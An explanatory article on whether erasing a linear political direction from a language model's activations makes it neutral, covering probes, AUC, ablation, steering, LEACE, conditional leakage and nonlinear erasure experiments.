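# Can removing a linear concept direction make a language model politically neutral?

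## Concept directions, and two meanings of a neutral model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Before each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers from the input text. Researchers can infer many properties of a text from these lists, including its language, sentiment and political lean. In several models, they have found directions in the space of all such lists that separate left-leaning from right-leaning text well. They can also change the numbers while the model runs. This suggests a simple way to address political bias by finding the political direction, deleting it, and checking whether the model becomes neutral.

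People want to correct political bias in language models because studies have found a left lean in the models' answers. Tam (2026) cites five of these studies in *The Neutral Mask* and points out that such studies typically use forced-choice questionnaires, which make a model agree or disagree and leave it no room to set out both sides. Whether deleting a concept direction would help depends on what the deletion does to the model's internal numbers and on which of two things people mean by "neutral".

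### From text to activations

A model first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes a correction and adds it to a running total called the residual stream. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) describes the correction in two parts. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms the result. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector, number by number, by a stored vector for each possible next token and adds up the products. A token with a larger sum, called the dot product, is more probable.

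The running total at a given layer is called the activation, or hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. Each token has one activation per layer, so a 40-token tweet produces 1,280 activations. Researchers often keep only the last token's activation at each layer. In this kind of model, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text.

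If the 4,096 numbers are treated as coordinates, each text is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Texts that share a property may lie towards one side of that space. A concept direction is a vector along which texts with the property differ from texts without it.

### Probes, and what AUC measures

To find such a direction, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the model's activations. They run the model on labelled texts, record the activations, train the probe on some of the texts, and test it on the rest. Training the probe does not change the model. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) did this with 190,491 tweets from sitting members of the US Congress, each labelled with its author's party, and trained one probe at each of Llama's 32 layers.

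Tam's probes are logistic regressions. A probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. It is linear because it uses a single weighted sum. The 4,096 weights form a vector in the same space as the activations, and that vector can serve as the concept direction. A text's score is the dot product of its activation with the direction. In Tam's set-up, a positive score means the text resembles Republican tweets.

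Another method takes less computation, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes it as widely used. It averages the activations of each group and subtracts one average from the other. The result can differ from the direction a trained probe gives for the same data, because the probe also depends on how the activation values vary together within each group.

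A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can pick up patterns that no single weighted sum expresses. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) therefore defines a property as decodable relative to a family of classifiers and a tolerated error rate, so a nonlinear family may succeed where a linear one fails. But high accuracy from a flexible probe may reflect what the probe can learn more than what the model encodes. Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), describes a control in which Hewitt and Liang replaced the true labels with random ones that a probe could learn only by memorising. Nonlinear probes tended to do nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, while linear probes showed a wider gap.

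The usual score for a probe is the AUC ("area under the curve"). As Google's *Classification* course page explains, this is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two Republican tweets score 0.9 and 0.2, and two Democratic tweets score 0.4 and −0.5. The Republican tweet scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

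At layer 18, Tam's probe reached an AUC of 0.935 on tweets outside its training data. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it answered correctly 64.4% of the time. These two figures are on different scales, and many tweets, such as holiday greetings, carry no party signal. A fairer comparison uses the distance between the parties' average probe scores, which Tam reports as 1.94 standard deviations. If the scores were bell-shaped and the parties equally common, one cut-off would sort roughly 83% of tweets correctly. By this rough estimate too, the activations contain much more information about party than the model's stated guesses do.

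### Ablation, steering and erasure

Ablation sets an activation's component along one direction to zero or another constant. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. In both cases, a researcher changes the activation at some layer, and the remaining layers process the changed version. The model's weights stay the same.

Write h for the activation and v for a direction of length 1. The component of h along v is the dot product h·v. Then:

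- ablation replaces h with h − (h·v)v
- steering replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and the sign sets which way the activation moves

The arithmetic is easier to follow with vectors of two numbers instead of 4,096. Let h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The component along v is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), which leaves (1.44, −1.08). Steering by −2 subtracts (1.2, 1.6), which leaves (1.8, −0.6). The last column of the table gives the component at right angles to v, along (0.8, −0.6).

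| | Activation | Component along v | Component at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| After ablation | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 | 1.8 |
| After steering by −2 | (1.8, −0.6) | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Neither edit changes the last column. If left-leaning texts tend to have larger values there than right-leaning ones, a new probe can still distinguish them after ablation. Removing one dimension from a real model with 4,096 leaves 4,095, and some of those may well contain information about a text's political leaning.

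Of the two edits in the table, only steering preserves the differences between texts along v. If a second text has a component of 0.6 along v, ablation sets both texts' components to 0, which removes the difference between them in that direction. Steering by −2 moves them to 0.6 and −1.4, which are as far apart as before. Steering every text by the same amount preserves all the differences between them, so a probe at that layer ranks the texts as it did before. Steering may change what the model writes, but it doesn't remove any information at the layer where it is applied.

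Linear erasure has a stricter target than ablating one direction. It edits the activations so that no linear probe, even one newly trained on the edited activations, can predict the concept better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for this and proves that it works, but only against linear probes.

One direction may also combine many narrower ones, which sparse autoencoders can help separate. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs each activation as a constant plus a weighted sum of a few of them. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately while using few features at once. Tam's dictionary has 32,768 features, of which at most 64 are active for any one activation. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. One of Tam's features responds to Republican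 attacks on the Biden administration. Researchers can ablate a feature's direction or steer with it, as they can with any other direction. But in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn that an inactive feature does not prove the information is absent, because a dictionary can split one concept across several features or fold a broad concept into a more specialised one.

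### Neutral inside, neutral in its answers

The UK government's *Civil Service code* requires officials to serve the government of the day "no matter what your own political beliefs are", and to behave so that a future government could rely on them too. These are rules about conduct. An official who briefs a minister on a tax bill has to know where each party stands on it, and that knowledge doesn't make the briefing partisan. A clerk who has never heard of the parties would still provide a lopsided service if they gave every visitor the same party's leaflet because it was the only one on the desk.

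A language model can likewise have one kind of neutrality without the other. Representational neutrality means that nobody can recover political lean from the activations. Output neutrality means that the model's answers favour no side by some stated standard, though people disagree about the standard. A political direction is more like the official's knowledge of the parties than like a vote. Its labels are based on who wrote the tweets, so it tracks whose writing a passage resembles, which is separate from which side the model's own answers will take.

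Llama 3.1 8B Instruct appears to have output neutrality without representational neutrality. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave 84 sentence openings, political and otherwise, to Instruct and to the version of the model before alignment training, the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The earlier version continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". Instruct called the topic complex and offered arguments on both sides, and Tam describes its output as balanced on every political prompt. Yet Tam's probe separated the parties in Instruct with an AUC of 0.935.

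*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example of how this can happen. A model scores two options and chooses the one with the higher score. The first option always wins, so the answer never varies, but the correct label can be read exactly from the losing option's score. If the label were political lean, the first option might score 5 for every text, while the second scored 1 for left-leaning texts and 2 for right-leaning ones. A reader could then tell a text's lean from the scores but not from the answer.

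Conversely, hiding a user's lean from a model does not by itself make the model's answers balanced. *LEACE* relies on the fact that a model's output cannot contain more information about a property than the activations from which the model computes it. If an edit removed every trace of a user's politics from those activations, the answers could no longer vary with the user's politics, but they could still all lean the same way. Consider a model, simpler than any real one, that gives a right-leaning answer whenever the component c along the political direction exceeds 0.5, and a left-leaning answer otherwise. A user with c = 2.6 gets the right-leaning answer and a user with c = −2.6 gets the left-leaning one. Ablation sets c to 0 for every user, so everyone gets the left-leaning answer.

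A model can also contain information that its later computation does not use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes this distinction between available and used information among its principles for research on model internals. A successful probe shows that information is available, but finding out whether anything depends on it requires an intervention, such as removing the information and watching what changes downstream. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, from a language model's activations. Properties that probes could read with high accuracy did not always matter much for the model's predictions.

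The reverse mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) swapped activations between images in image models that count objects, to see which swaps changed the count. In the middle layers, swapping the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the same positions, but swapping those activations no longer affected the answer. By analogy, a political direction with a high AUC might have little influence on what a model writes, and a slant in its answers might come from somewhere that no political probe has identified.

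Removing a direction could therefore make a model neutral in either of two senses. It might prevent every probe, including nonlinear ones, from detecting political lean. Researchers can test this by training new probes on the edited activations, although one probe's failure doesn't rule out that a better one would succeed. Removing the direction might also make the model's answers even-handed, which someone has to check by reading them.

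## What linear erasure guarantees, and what it leaves readable

*LEACE* proves that no linear probe can predict a property better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean activation. For political party, the activations for Republican texts and for Democratic texts must average to the same 4,096 numbers. Researchers call this state linear guardedness.

"Better" means a lower loss, which is the penalty for wrong predictions that the probe is trained to minimize. The theorem covers every convex loss, meaning one where the penalty on the average of two predictions is never larger than the average of the two penalties. Squared error and the loss used in logistic regression are both convex.

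### Why equal means block linear probes

Suppose a linear probe predicts 0.4 for one Republican text and 0.8 for another, and the correct answer for both is 1. The squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. If the probe had predicted 0.6 for both texts, the average would have been 0.16. With any linear probe and any convex loss, replacing the predictions for a group like this with their average never increases the loss.

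A linear probe's average prediction for a group equals its prediction at the group's mean activation. If both parties have the same mean activation, replacing each prediction with its party's average gives the same constant guess for both parties. So for every linear probe, some constant guess does at least as well.

Conversely, if the two parties' mean activations differ, some linear probe beats the best constant guess. Let δ be the Republican mean minus the Democratic mean, and let p be the share of Republican texts. A logistic regression with all its weights at zero does best by predicting p for every text. At that point, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)δ, so unless δ is zero, moving the weights slightly towards δ lowers the loss. The quantity p(1 − p)δ is also the covariance between the activation and the party label, so linear guardedness is equivalent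 to zero covariance between the label and every coordinate of the activation.

### The smallest edit that works

Ablating the mean difference δ makes the means equal, so it already achieves linear guardedness. So does any other linear edit that sends δ to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that achieves it with the smallest average squared change to the activations. Its formula is

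r(h) = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ)

where h is the activation and μ is the mean of all activations. The formula works in four steps:

1. Subtract μ and multiply by W, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix Σ. This step, called whitening, rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated.
2. Multiply by P, which keeps only the part that lies along the whitened mean difference, Wδ.
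3. Multiply by W⁻¹ to undo the whitening.
4. Subtract the result from the original activation.

With more than two groups, P keeps several directions, at most one fewer than the number of groups. If the activations do not vary along some direction, Σ has no inverse, so the formula uses a pseudoinverse.

For two groups, the formula simplifies to r(h) = h − s(h)δ, where s(h) = w·(h − μ)/(w·δ) and w = Σ⁻¹δ. The vector w is proportional to the weight vector of the least-squares linear probe. LEACE therefore scores each text's representation h using w, then moves it along the mean difference δ in proportion to the score, whereas ablation uses a single direction for both steps.

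### Why deleting a probe's weights is weaker

The difference matters because many political directions, including Tam's, are the weights of a trained probe. Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of 4,096. The two parties have equally many texts, their mean activations differ by δ = (1, 1), and each party's activations are normally distributed. Within each party, the first number has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated.

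The best linear probe has weights w = (0.25, 1), which favor the second number because it is less noisy. The parties' average scores differ by 1.25, and the standard deviation within each party is √1.25, or about 1.12, so the averages are 1.25/√1.25 ≈ 1.12 standard deviations apart. For bell-shaped groups with equal spread, a gap of d standard deviations gives an AUC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Here the AUC is 0.785.

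Ablating w leaves only the part of each activation that lies along (4, −1), at right angles to w. In that direction the party means are 4 − 1 = 3 apart, and the standard deviation within each party is √(16 × 4 + 1), or about 8.06. The gap is 0.37 standard deviations, so a newly trained linear probe reaches an AUC of about 0.60. The old probe gave the first number little weight because that number was noisy, so deleting the probe's direction leaves much of the first number's information in place.

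LEACE leaves nothing for a linear probe to detect in this example. If the overall mean is (0, 0), the party means are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). LEACE subtracts the same amount from both numbers, 0.2 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, which moves both party means to (0, 0).

| Edit | Distance between party means | AUC of a new linear probe | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 0.785 | 0 |
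| Ablate the probe's weights, w | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.54 |
| Ablate the mean difference, δ | 0 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| LEACE | 0 | 0.50 | 2.10 |

Ablating w and applying LEACE both move every text onto the line where the old probe's score is zero. LEACE moves texts along δ, which brings the party means together. Ablation moves them along w, which leaves the means apart unless w and δ point the same way, in which case the two edits are identical. *MidSteer* (2026) proves a similar result, that deleting a concept's steering direction is a special case of LEACE when the activations have mean zero and are already whitened.

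Researchers can also repeat the deletion, training a new probe each round and removing its weights. This is called iterative nullspace projection, and it can take many rounds. *LEACE* compares it with the closed formula by using each to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, an older Google language model. The formula removed 17 dimensions. The iterative method had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

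A small example from the same paper shows how LEACE can remove a label with a smaller change to the activation than ablating the mean difference. An activation has two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 at random, and the second is the first plus a label that is also +1 or −1 at random. Only the second number correlates with the label, so ablation sets that number to zero, and the average squared change is 2. LEACE replaces the second number with a copy of the first, and the average squared change is 1. Both edits remove the label, but LEACE keeps the part of the second number that is unrelated to the label.

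### Equal means, different shapes

Two groups can have the same mean but different distributions. Suppose half of party A's texts sit at +1 along some direction and half at −1, while all of party B's texts sit at 0. Both means are 0, so linear guardedness already holds and LEACE changes nothing. But a classifier can still identify the party of every text by checking whether the text lies more than 0.5 from 0 in either direction.

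A language model can do the same thing in its next layer. For example, a feed-forward network can have two units, one that outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and another that does the same for −x. The sum of their outputs is the absolute value of x, which is 1 for party A and 0 for party B, so a linear probe could read the party perfectly after that layer. *LEACE* includes a procedure that fits a new edit at every layer, which would remove this new linear signal where it appeared. Experiments on gender and race suggest that real activations contain such patterns, because nonlinear probes often recover the concept after linear erasure.

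The example also shows that a linear rule can still beat chance after erasure. A person could label every text whose raw number is above 0.5 "party A". That rule catches half of party A's texts and makes no mistakes on party B's, so if the parties are equally common, it is right 75% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a count of mistakes is not a convex loss, and a logistic regression trained on these texts would still learn to make the same prediction for every text. But even when a probe's training loss is at chance, a linear cut-off may still have better-than-chance accuracy.

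### What a later classifier can give away

People may use edited activations for tasks other than predicting the erased property. For example, they might train a sentiment classifier on them and hope that its answers no longer depend on the author's party. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, worked out when that hope is justified for log-linear classifiers, which include logistic regression and its multiclass version.

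Suppose the two parties are equally common and no linear classifier can identify party from the edited activations with more than 51% accuracy. Then any linear yes-or-no classifier that uses those activations outputs "yes" at rates that differ by at most two percentage points between the parties. If the rates differed by more, its output would identify party with more than 51% accuracy. Equal means alone do not guarantee the 51% limit assumed here, as the 75% cut-off shows.

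With more than two answers, the protection can fail completely. Suppose party A's texts sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and party B's at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so both means are (0, 0). A classifier with four answers, whose weight vectors are (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), chooses the answer with the highest score. It assigns each text to its quadrant, which determines the party. The scores contain no linear trace of party, because each answer's average score is the same for both parties, but choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step that reveals the party.

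Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on short biographies labelled by gender and profession, using BERT's activations and an earlier linear eraser. They first trained ordinary classifiers to distinguish two professions, using 15 random pairs, and these leaked little about gender. They then trained classifiers with arbitrary labels that served only to reveal gender. With four to eight labels, these recovered gender perfectly. Because these classifiers were built to leak gender, the result doesn't show that a classifier trained to recognise many professions would leak as much by accident.

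The distinction matters for language models because their last step is a classifier with a very large number of labels, one for each possible next token. The scores it computes are linear in the activation, but the choice of token is not, so the most likely next token could still depend on party after a perfect linear erasure at the last layer. Earlier work had suggested that this step could not recover an erased concept because it is linear.

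### Can an edit defeat every probe?

Replacing all activations with zeros defeats every probe, linear or nonlinear, but it also destroys everything else the model has computed. Removing one property while keeping the rest is harder. *LEACE* conjectures that no tractable method can do this against nonlinear probes in general without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated.

The reasoning draws on cryptography. Erasing information is probably at least as hard as finding it, and an activation could in principle contain an encrypted party label. Someone without the key could not tell the label from noise, and so could not selectively remove it, but anyone with the key could still read it. A general guarantee is hard to get because it would have to cover this worst case. There is no obvious reason training would make a language model encrypt party, though, and erasing it from real activations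 may be much easier.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to extend linear erasure with kernels, which let a linear method work on nonlinear combinations of the original numbers. In practice, the method could block specific kinds of nonlinear probe, but other kinds could still predict the concept.

Later work has found conditions under which complete erasure is possible. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that an edited activation can retain at most the information in the original that the concept doesn't already provide. If a text's activation held 10 bits of information, and knowing the party accounted for 1 bit, at most 9 bits could survive. It also gives edits that reach this limit in certain cases by matching the probability distributions of the different groups. These results assume that the set of possible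 activations is finite and that no activation occurs in more than one group. An editor also needs to know the distributions well enough to match them, which fits the conjecture's exception for data whose origin is known in detail.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) instead train one network to turn each activation into a shorter or rearranged code, and a second to rebuild the activation from that code plus the concept's label. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises any statistical dependence between the code and the concept. If the rebuilding is perfect and the code is fully independent of the concept, no probe, linear or nonlinear, can read the concept from the code, and the code retains all the other information in the activation.

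The proof applies to the end state, which training is not guaranteed to reach. It also assumes that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of the concept. Simai and colleagues call this assumption idealised and explain that without it, perfect erasure and perfect preservation can be incompatible. In a simulation, small departures from independence did little damage. For political text, the departure may not be small, because parties tend to talk about different topics.

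### When party and subject go together

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case with a toy vocabulary, where the verb "walk" appears only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, as "goes". A model has one direction for singular versus plural and another for which verb it is. Deleting the first direction leaves grammatical number readable from the second, because each verb appears in only one form. Removing all information about number would require deleting both directions.

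Party and subject are less closely linked, but the same difficulty arises. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of information about party. The first, imputation, comes from the subject alone. If one party writes more about immigration, for example, an immigration text is more likely to come from that party. The second, conditional leakage, is the information an activation carries about party among texts on the same subject. Standard erasers, including LEACE, work on the whole population and do not distinguish the two.

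In a hypothetical dataset, 70% of party A's texts and 30% of party B's are about immigration. A classifier that uses only the topic is given one text from each party and picks the immigration text as A's. With probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, A's text is about immigration and B's is not, so the classifier is right. With probability 0.42, both texts or neither are about immigration, and it picks at random. Its AUC is therefore 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.7, without using any of the language model's activations.

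Suppose a linear probe scores how much a text is about immigration. In both parties, immigration texts average 2 and other texts average 0, each with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 1. Among texts on the same subject, the score therefore doesn't help identify the party. But 70% of A's texts are about immigration and only 30% of B's, so A's overall average is 1.4 and B's is 0.6. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal. Suppose an eraser makes them equal by lowering A's scores by 0.4 and raising B's by 0.4.

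| Average immigration score | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration texts | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Other texts | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| All texts | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The edit has two side effects. First, it makes subjects harder to distinguish in the most common pairs of texts from different parties. These pairs follow the association between party and subject, with an immigration text from A and a non-immigration text from B. The distance between the two texts falls from 2 standard deviations to 1.2, and the AUC for subject falls from 0.92 to 0.80. For the opposite pairs, with an immigration text from B and a non-immigration text from A, the AUC rises to 0.98. If the parties are equally common, the AUC over all pairs falls to about 0.87.

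Second, the edit makes party predictable from the score within a subject, which it was not before. Among immigration texts, B's average is now 0.8 higher than A's. Given one immigration text from each party, someone who guesses that the higher-scoring one is B's would be right about 71% of the time (an AUC of 0.71).

A better linear eraser would not solve this. Suppose the activations keep a linear difference between immigration texts and other texts, and the two parties have the same mean within each subject. A's overall mean is then a 70:30 mixture of the two subjects' means and B's is a 30:70 mixture, so they differ by 0.4 times the gap between the subjects' means. The overall means can be equal only if that gap is zero, which would remove the linear subject signal. A proof by He and colleagues shows that, for any association between two binary labels such as party and subject, no edit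 can be linearly guarded both overall and within each subject while keeping a linear subject signal.

The same conflict arises with nonlinear erasure. The second half of the proof shows that if edited activations are completely independent of party but still contain information about an associated subject, they must reveal information about party to someone who knows the subject. Even when party and subject are unrelated, independence across all texts does not guarantee independence within a subject. For example, an activation could record a single bit that is 1 for party A's immigration texts and party B's texts on other subjects, and 0 for the rest. If all four combinations are equally common, the bit alone reveals nothing about party, but someone who also knows whether the text is about immigration can identify the party with certainty.

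When there are two groups, LEACE removes only one direction, which mixes party differences within subjects with the difference between subjects. If the parties differ in one direction when they write about immigration and in another when they write about taxes, removing a single direction cannot remove both differences. Party can then remain readable within a subject (conditional leakage), even if both parties choose their subjects in the same proportions.

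He and colleagues therefore propose a variant, task-conditional LEACE, that equalises the group means within each subject but lets the overall means differ. With two subjects, it removes up to two directions. Applied to politics, the variant would treat the information in an activation that a text is about immigration as legitimate content, while ordinary LEACE treats it as partly a trace of party. One argument for the variant is that a model needs this information to answer questions about immigration. Stopping the model from guessing a user's party from their choice of subject would require ordinary LEACE.

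### Tests on X-rays and faces

He and colleagues tested their predictions on embeddings, the lists of numbers an image model computes for a picture. The proofs hold for any vectors, but the size of each effect could be quite different in political text.

The main case used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The legitimate task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the property to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one, so the diagnosis alone predicts a tube with an AUC of 0.886.

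The table gives results for an image model, RAD-DINO, on patients whose X-rays the researchers kept out of training. The first row is for a probe that uses only the embedding. The second and third rows measure how well a probe that is also given the diagnosis detects a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Where a row doesn't specify a linear or nonlinear probe, the figure comes from whichever did better on validation data.

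| AUC for | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, a probe could still detect a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771. Two common checks did not reveal this because they were run only on the whole population. In the first, a linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. In the second, a probe without access to the diagnosis scored 0.804, lower than the score from the diagnosis alone, so the embeddings seemed to add nothing.

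With LEACE, the linear probe for collapsed lungs, the legitimate task, lost 0.176 in AUC. As the theory predicts, most of that loss (73%) came from comparisons between a patient with a tube and one without. The probe detected treated collapsed lungs better than untreated ones before the edit and worse afterwards. The nonlinear probe lost only 0.021, so most of the diagnostic information was still in the embeddings, in a form that a linear probe could no longer use. Task-conditional LEACE avoided 76% of the linear loss at about the same conditional leakage, though neither version stopped nonlinear probes from recovering the erased concept.

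The linear results test the incompatibility proof most closely, because nonlinear probes can also exploit patterns that linear erasers are not designed to remove. LEACE reduced linear conditional leakage substantially, from 0.822 to 0.606, but did not eliminate it. Some of the remaining leakage came from fitting the eraser on one set of patients and testing it on another. To exclude this effect, the researchers also fitted the erasers on the same embeddings they tested. After LEACE, a linear probe with access to the diagnosis then scored 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after the task-conditional version. Part of the leakage therefore comes from the target itself, as the proof predicts, but the linear part is modest even with an association this strong.

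Two other erasure methods did no better. SPLINCE equalises the overall means while preserving the covariance between the embeddings and the diagnosis. For new linear probes trained on the edited embeddings, its results differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009. The other method uses each patient's chest-tube label to subtract the average difference between the groups, much like the shifts of 0.4 in the table of immigration scores. It made conditional leakage worse than no erasure did, raising a nonlinear probe's AUC among patients with the same diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the image model.

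The second test used celebrity face photographs from the CelebA collection, labeled for attributes such as smiling or high cheekbones. He and colleagues ran 85 pairs of attributes through four image models, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the property to hide. Most pairs were only weakly associated. After LEACE, linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser and 0.538 to 0.554 on new people, so the linear guarantee held only approximately outside the fitting data. The best probes with access to the task label still reached average AUCs of 0.860 to 0.900 among faces with the same task label. By this measure, LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original conditional leakage.

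Nonlinear probes account for most of that figure. With embeddings from CLIP, one of the four models, a linear probe given the task label reached only 0.579 on average, and 0.619 in the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations. The face results therefore mainly show how much information a linear eraser leaves for nonlinear probes, and only secondarily show the conflict between overall and conditional erasure.

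Erasure caused a small loss across all pairs, which grew with the strength of the association. In comparisons across groups, the linear task probe lost 0.011 to 0.014 in AUC on average, and 0.031 to 0.039 in the most strongly associated third of pairs. The formula behind the drop from 0.92 to 0.80 predicted these losses to within 0.003 on average when it used AUCs measured after erasure, and almost as well when it used only AUCs from before. Someone planning to erase party from a model's activations could therefore estimate in advance how much linear information about an associated subject would also be lost. Task-conditional LEACE reduced the loss for strongly associated pairs, but over all 85 pairs the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

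## Experiments that erase gender or race and then try to recover it

Experiments on text measure how much nonlinear probes recover after linear erasure, and what it costs to stop them. Most of these experiments erase gender or race, and they share a design:

1. Run labelled texts through a language model and keep one vector per text, called its embedding. This is usually one token's activation or an average over all tokens.
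2. Fit an eraser on some of the texts, using their gender or race labels.
3. Train new probes on the edited embeddings and test them on texts that neither the eraser nor the probes have seen.
4. Train another classifier on the same embeddings for a useful task, such as recognising a person's profession, and compare its accuracy before and after the edit.

The probes in step 3 have to be new, because an edit that makes the old probe fail can still leave plenty of information that another probe can detect. Researchers compare a new probe's accuracy with the accuracy of always guessing the larger group.

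Two datasets recur in this work. One, Bias in Bios, contains short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses a version with 399,423 biographies, in which always guessing "male" is right about 53.5% of the time. Some professions are mostly female and others mostly male, so gender is linked to the task of predicting profession, much as party is linked to subject in political text.

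DIAL contains tweets labelled as happy or sad and as written in African-American English or Standard American English. Researchers use the dialect label to stand for race, though Simai and colleagues point out that it is only a proxy and is not self-reported. Saillenfest and Lemberger used 176,000 tweets balanced on both labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time on either. None of these datasets has party labels, so any conclusion about erasing political lean is an inference from other attributes.

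### From one gender direction to nonlinear erasers

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues identified a gender direction in word embeddings, which are vectors for single words, and removed each word's component along it. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg showed that gender could still be recovered from the embeddings after this removal. Fan, Tian and colleagues write in *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) that this finding motivated the stronger linear methods that followed, including iterative nullspace projection in 2020 and LEACE in 2023.

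Saillenfest and Lemberger found that a nonlinear probe can still recover gender after linear erasure, even when a single direction defines it. They used 21,996 words that earlier researchers had labeled male, female or neutral by measuring each word's component along a gender direction. After LEACE removed two of the 300 dimensions, a newly trained neural network still told male words from female ones 96.3% of the time, compared with 100% before the removal. The other 298 dimensions are evidently related to the deleted ones in a way that lets the network distinguish the groups even though their averages are equal.

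Researchers tried kernel erasure in 2022, and it blocked some kinds of nonlinear probe but not others. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that the method turns an embedding's numbers into a much longer list of nonlinear combinations, then erases the attribute from that list only linearly. A probe that looks for nonlinear patterns in the list can therefore still recover the attribute. The method would make the embedding fully independent of the attribute only if the longer list roughly followed a normal distribution.

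### How much has to go before gender is unreadable

Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, also deletes directions, but it chooses them by a stricter test than equal means. It looks for a set of directions to keep such that the two groups have the same distribution after all the others are deleted.

LEOPARD compares distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy. This is calculated from a similarity score for pairs of points, which is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within one group, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average across groups. With the type of similarity score LEOPARD uses, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical.

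In the earlier case that linear erasure leaves unchanged, half of party A's texts are at +1, half are at −1, and all of party B's are at 0. If the similarity between two texts at distance d is exp(−d²/2), the average similarity is 0.57 within A, 1 within B and 0.61 between A and B. The squared discrepancy is 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35, so the method detects a difference between the parties even though their means are equal.

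The user chooses how many directions to keep, and a training procedure then adjusts them to minimize the discrepancy. LEOPARD works better when LEACE runs first, because LEOPARD matches whole distributions only approximately, which can leave a small difference in means that a probe can detect. The table gives results for this combination on Bias in Bios with BERT embeddings.

| Dimensions kept | Gender, nonlinear probe | Profession |
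|---|---|---|
| 768 (no edit) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 767 (LEACE alone) | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| 750 | 97.1% | 79.1% |
| 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

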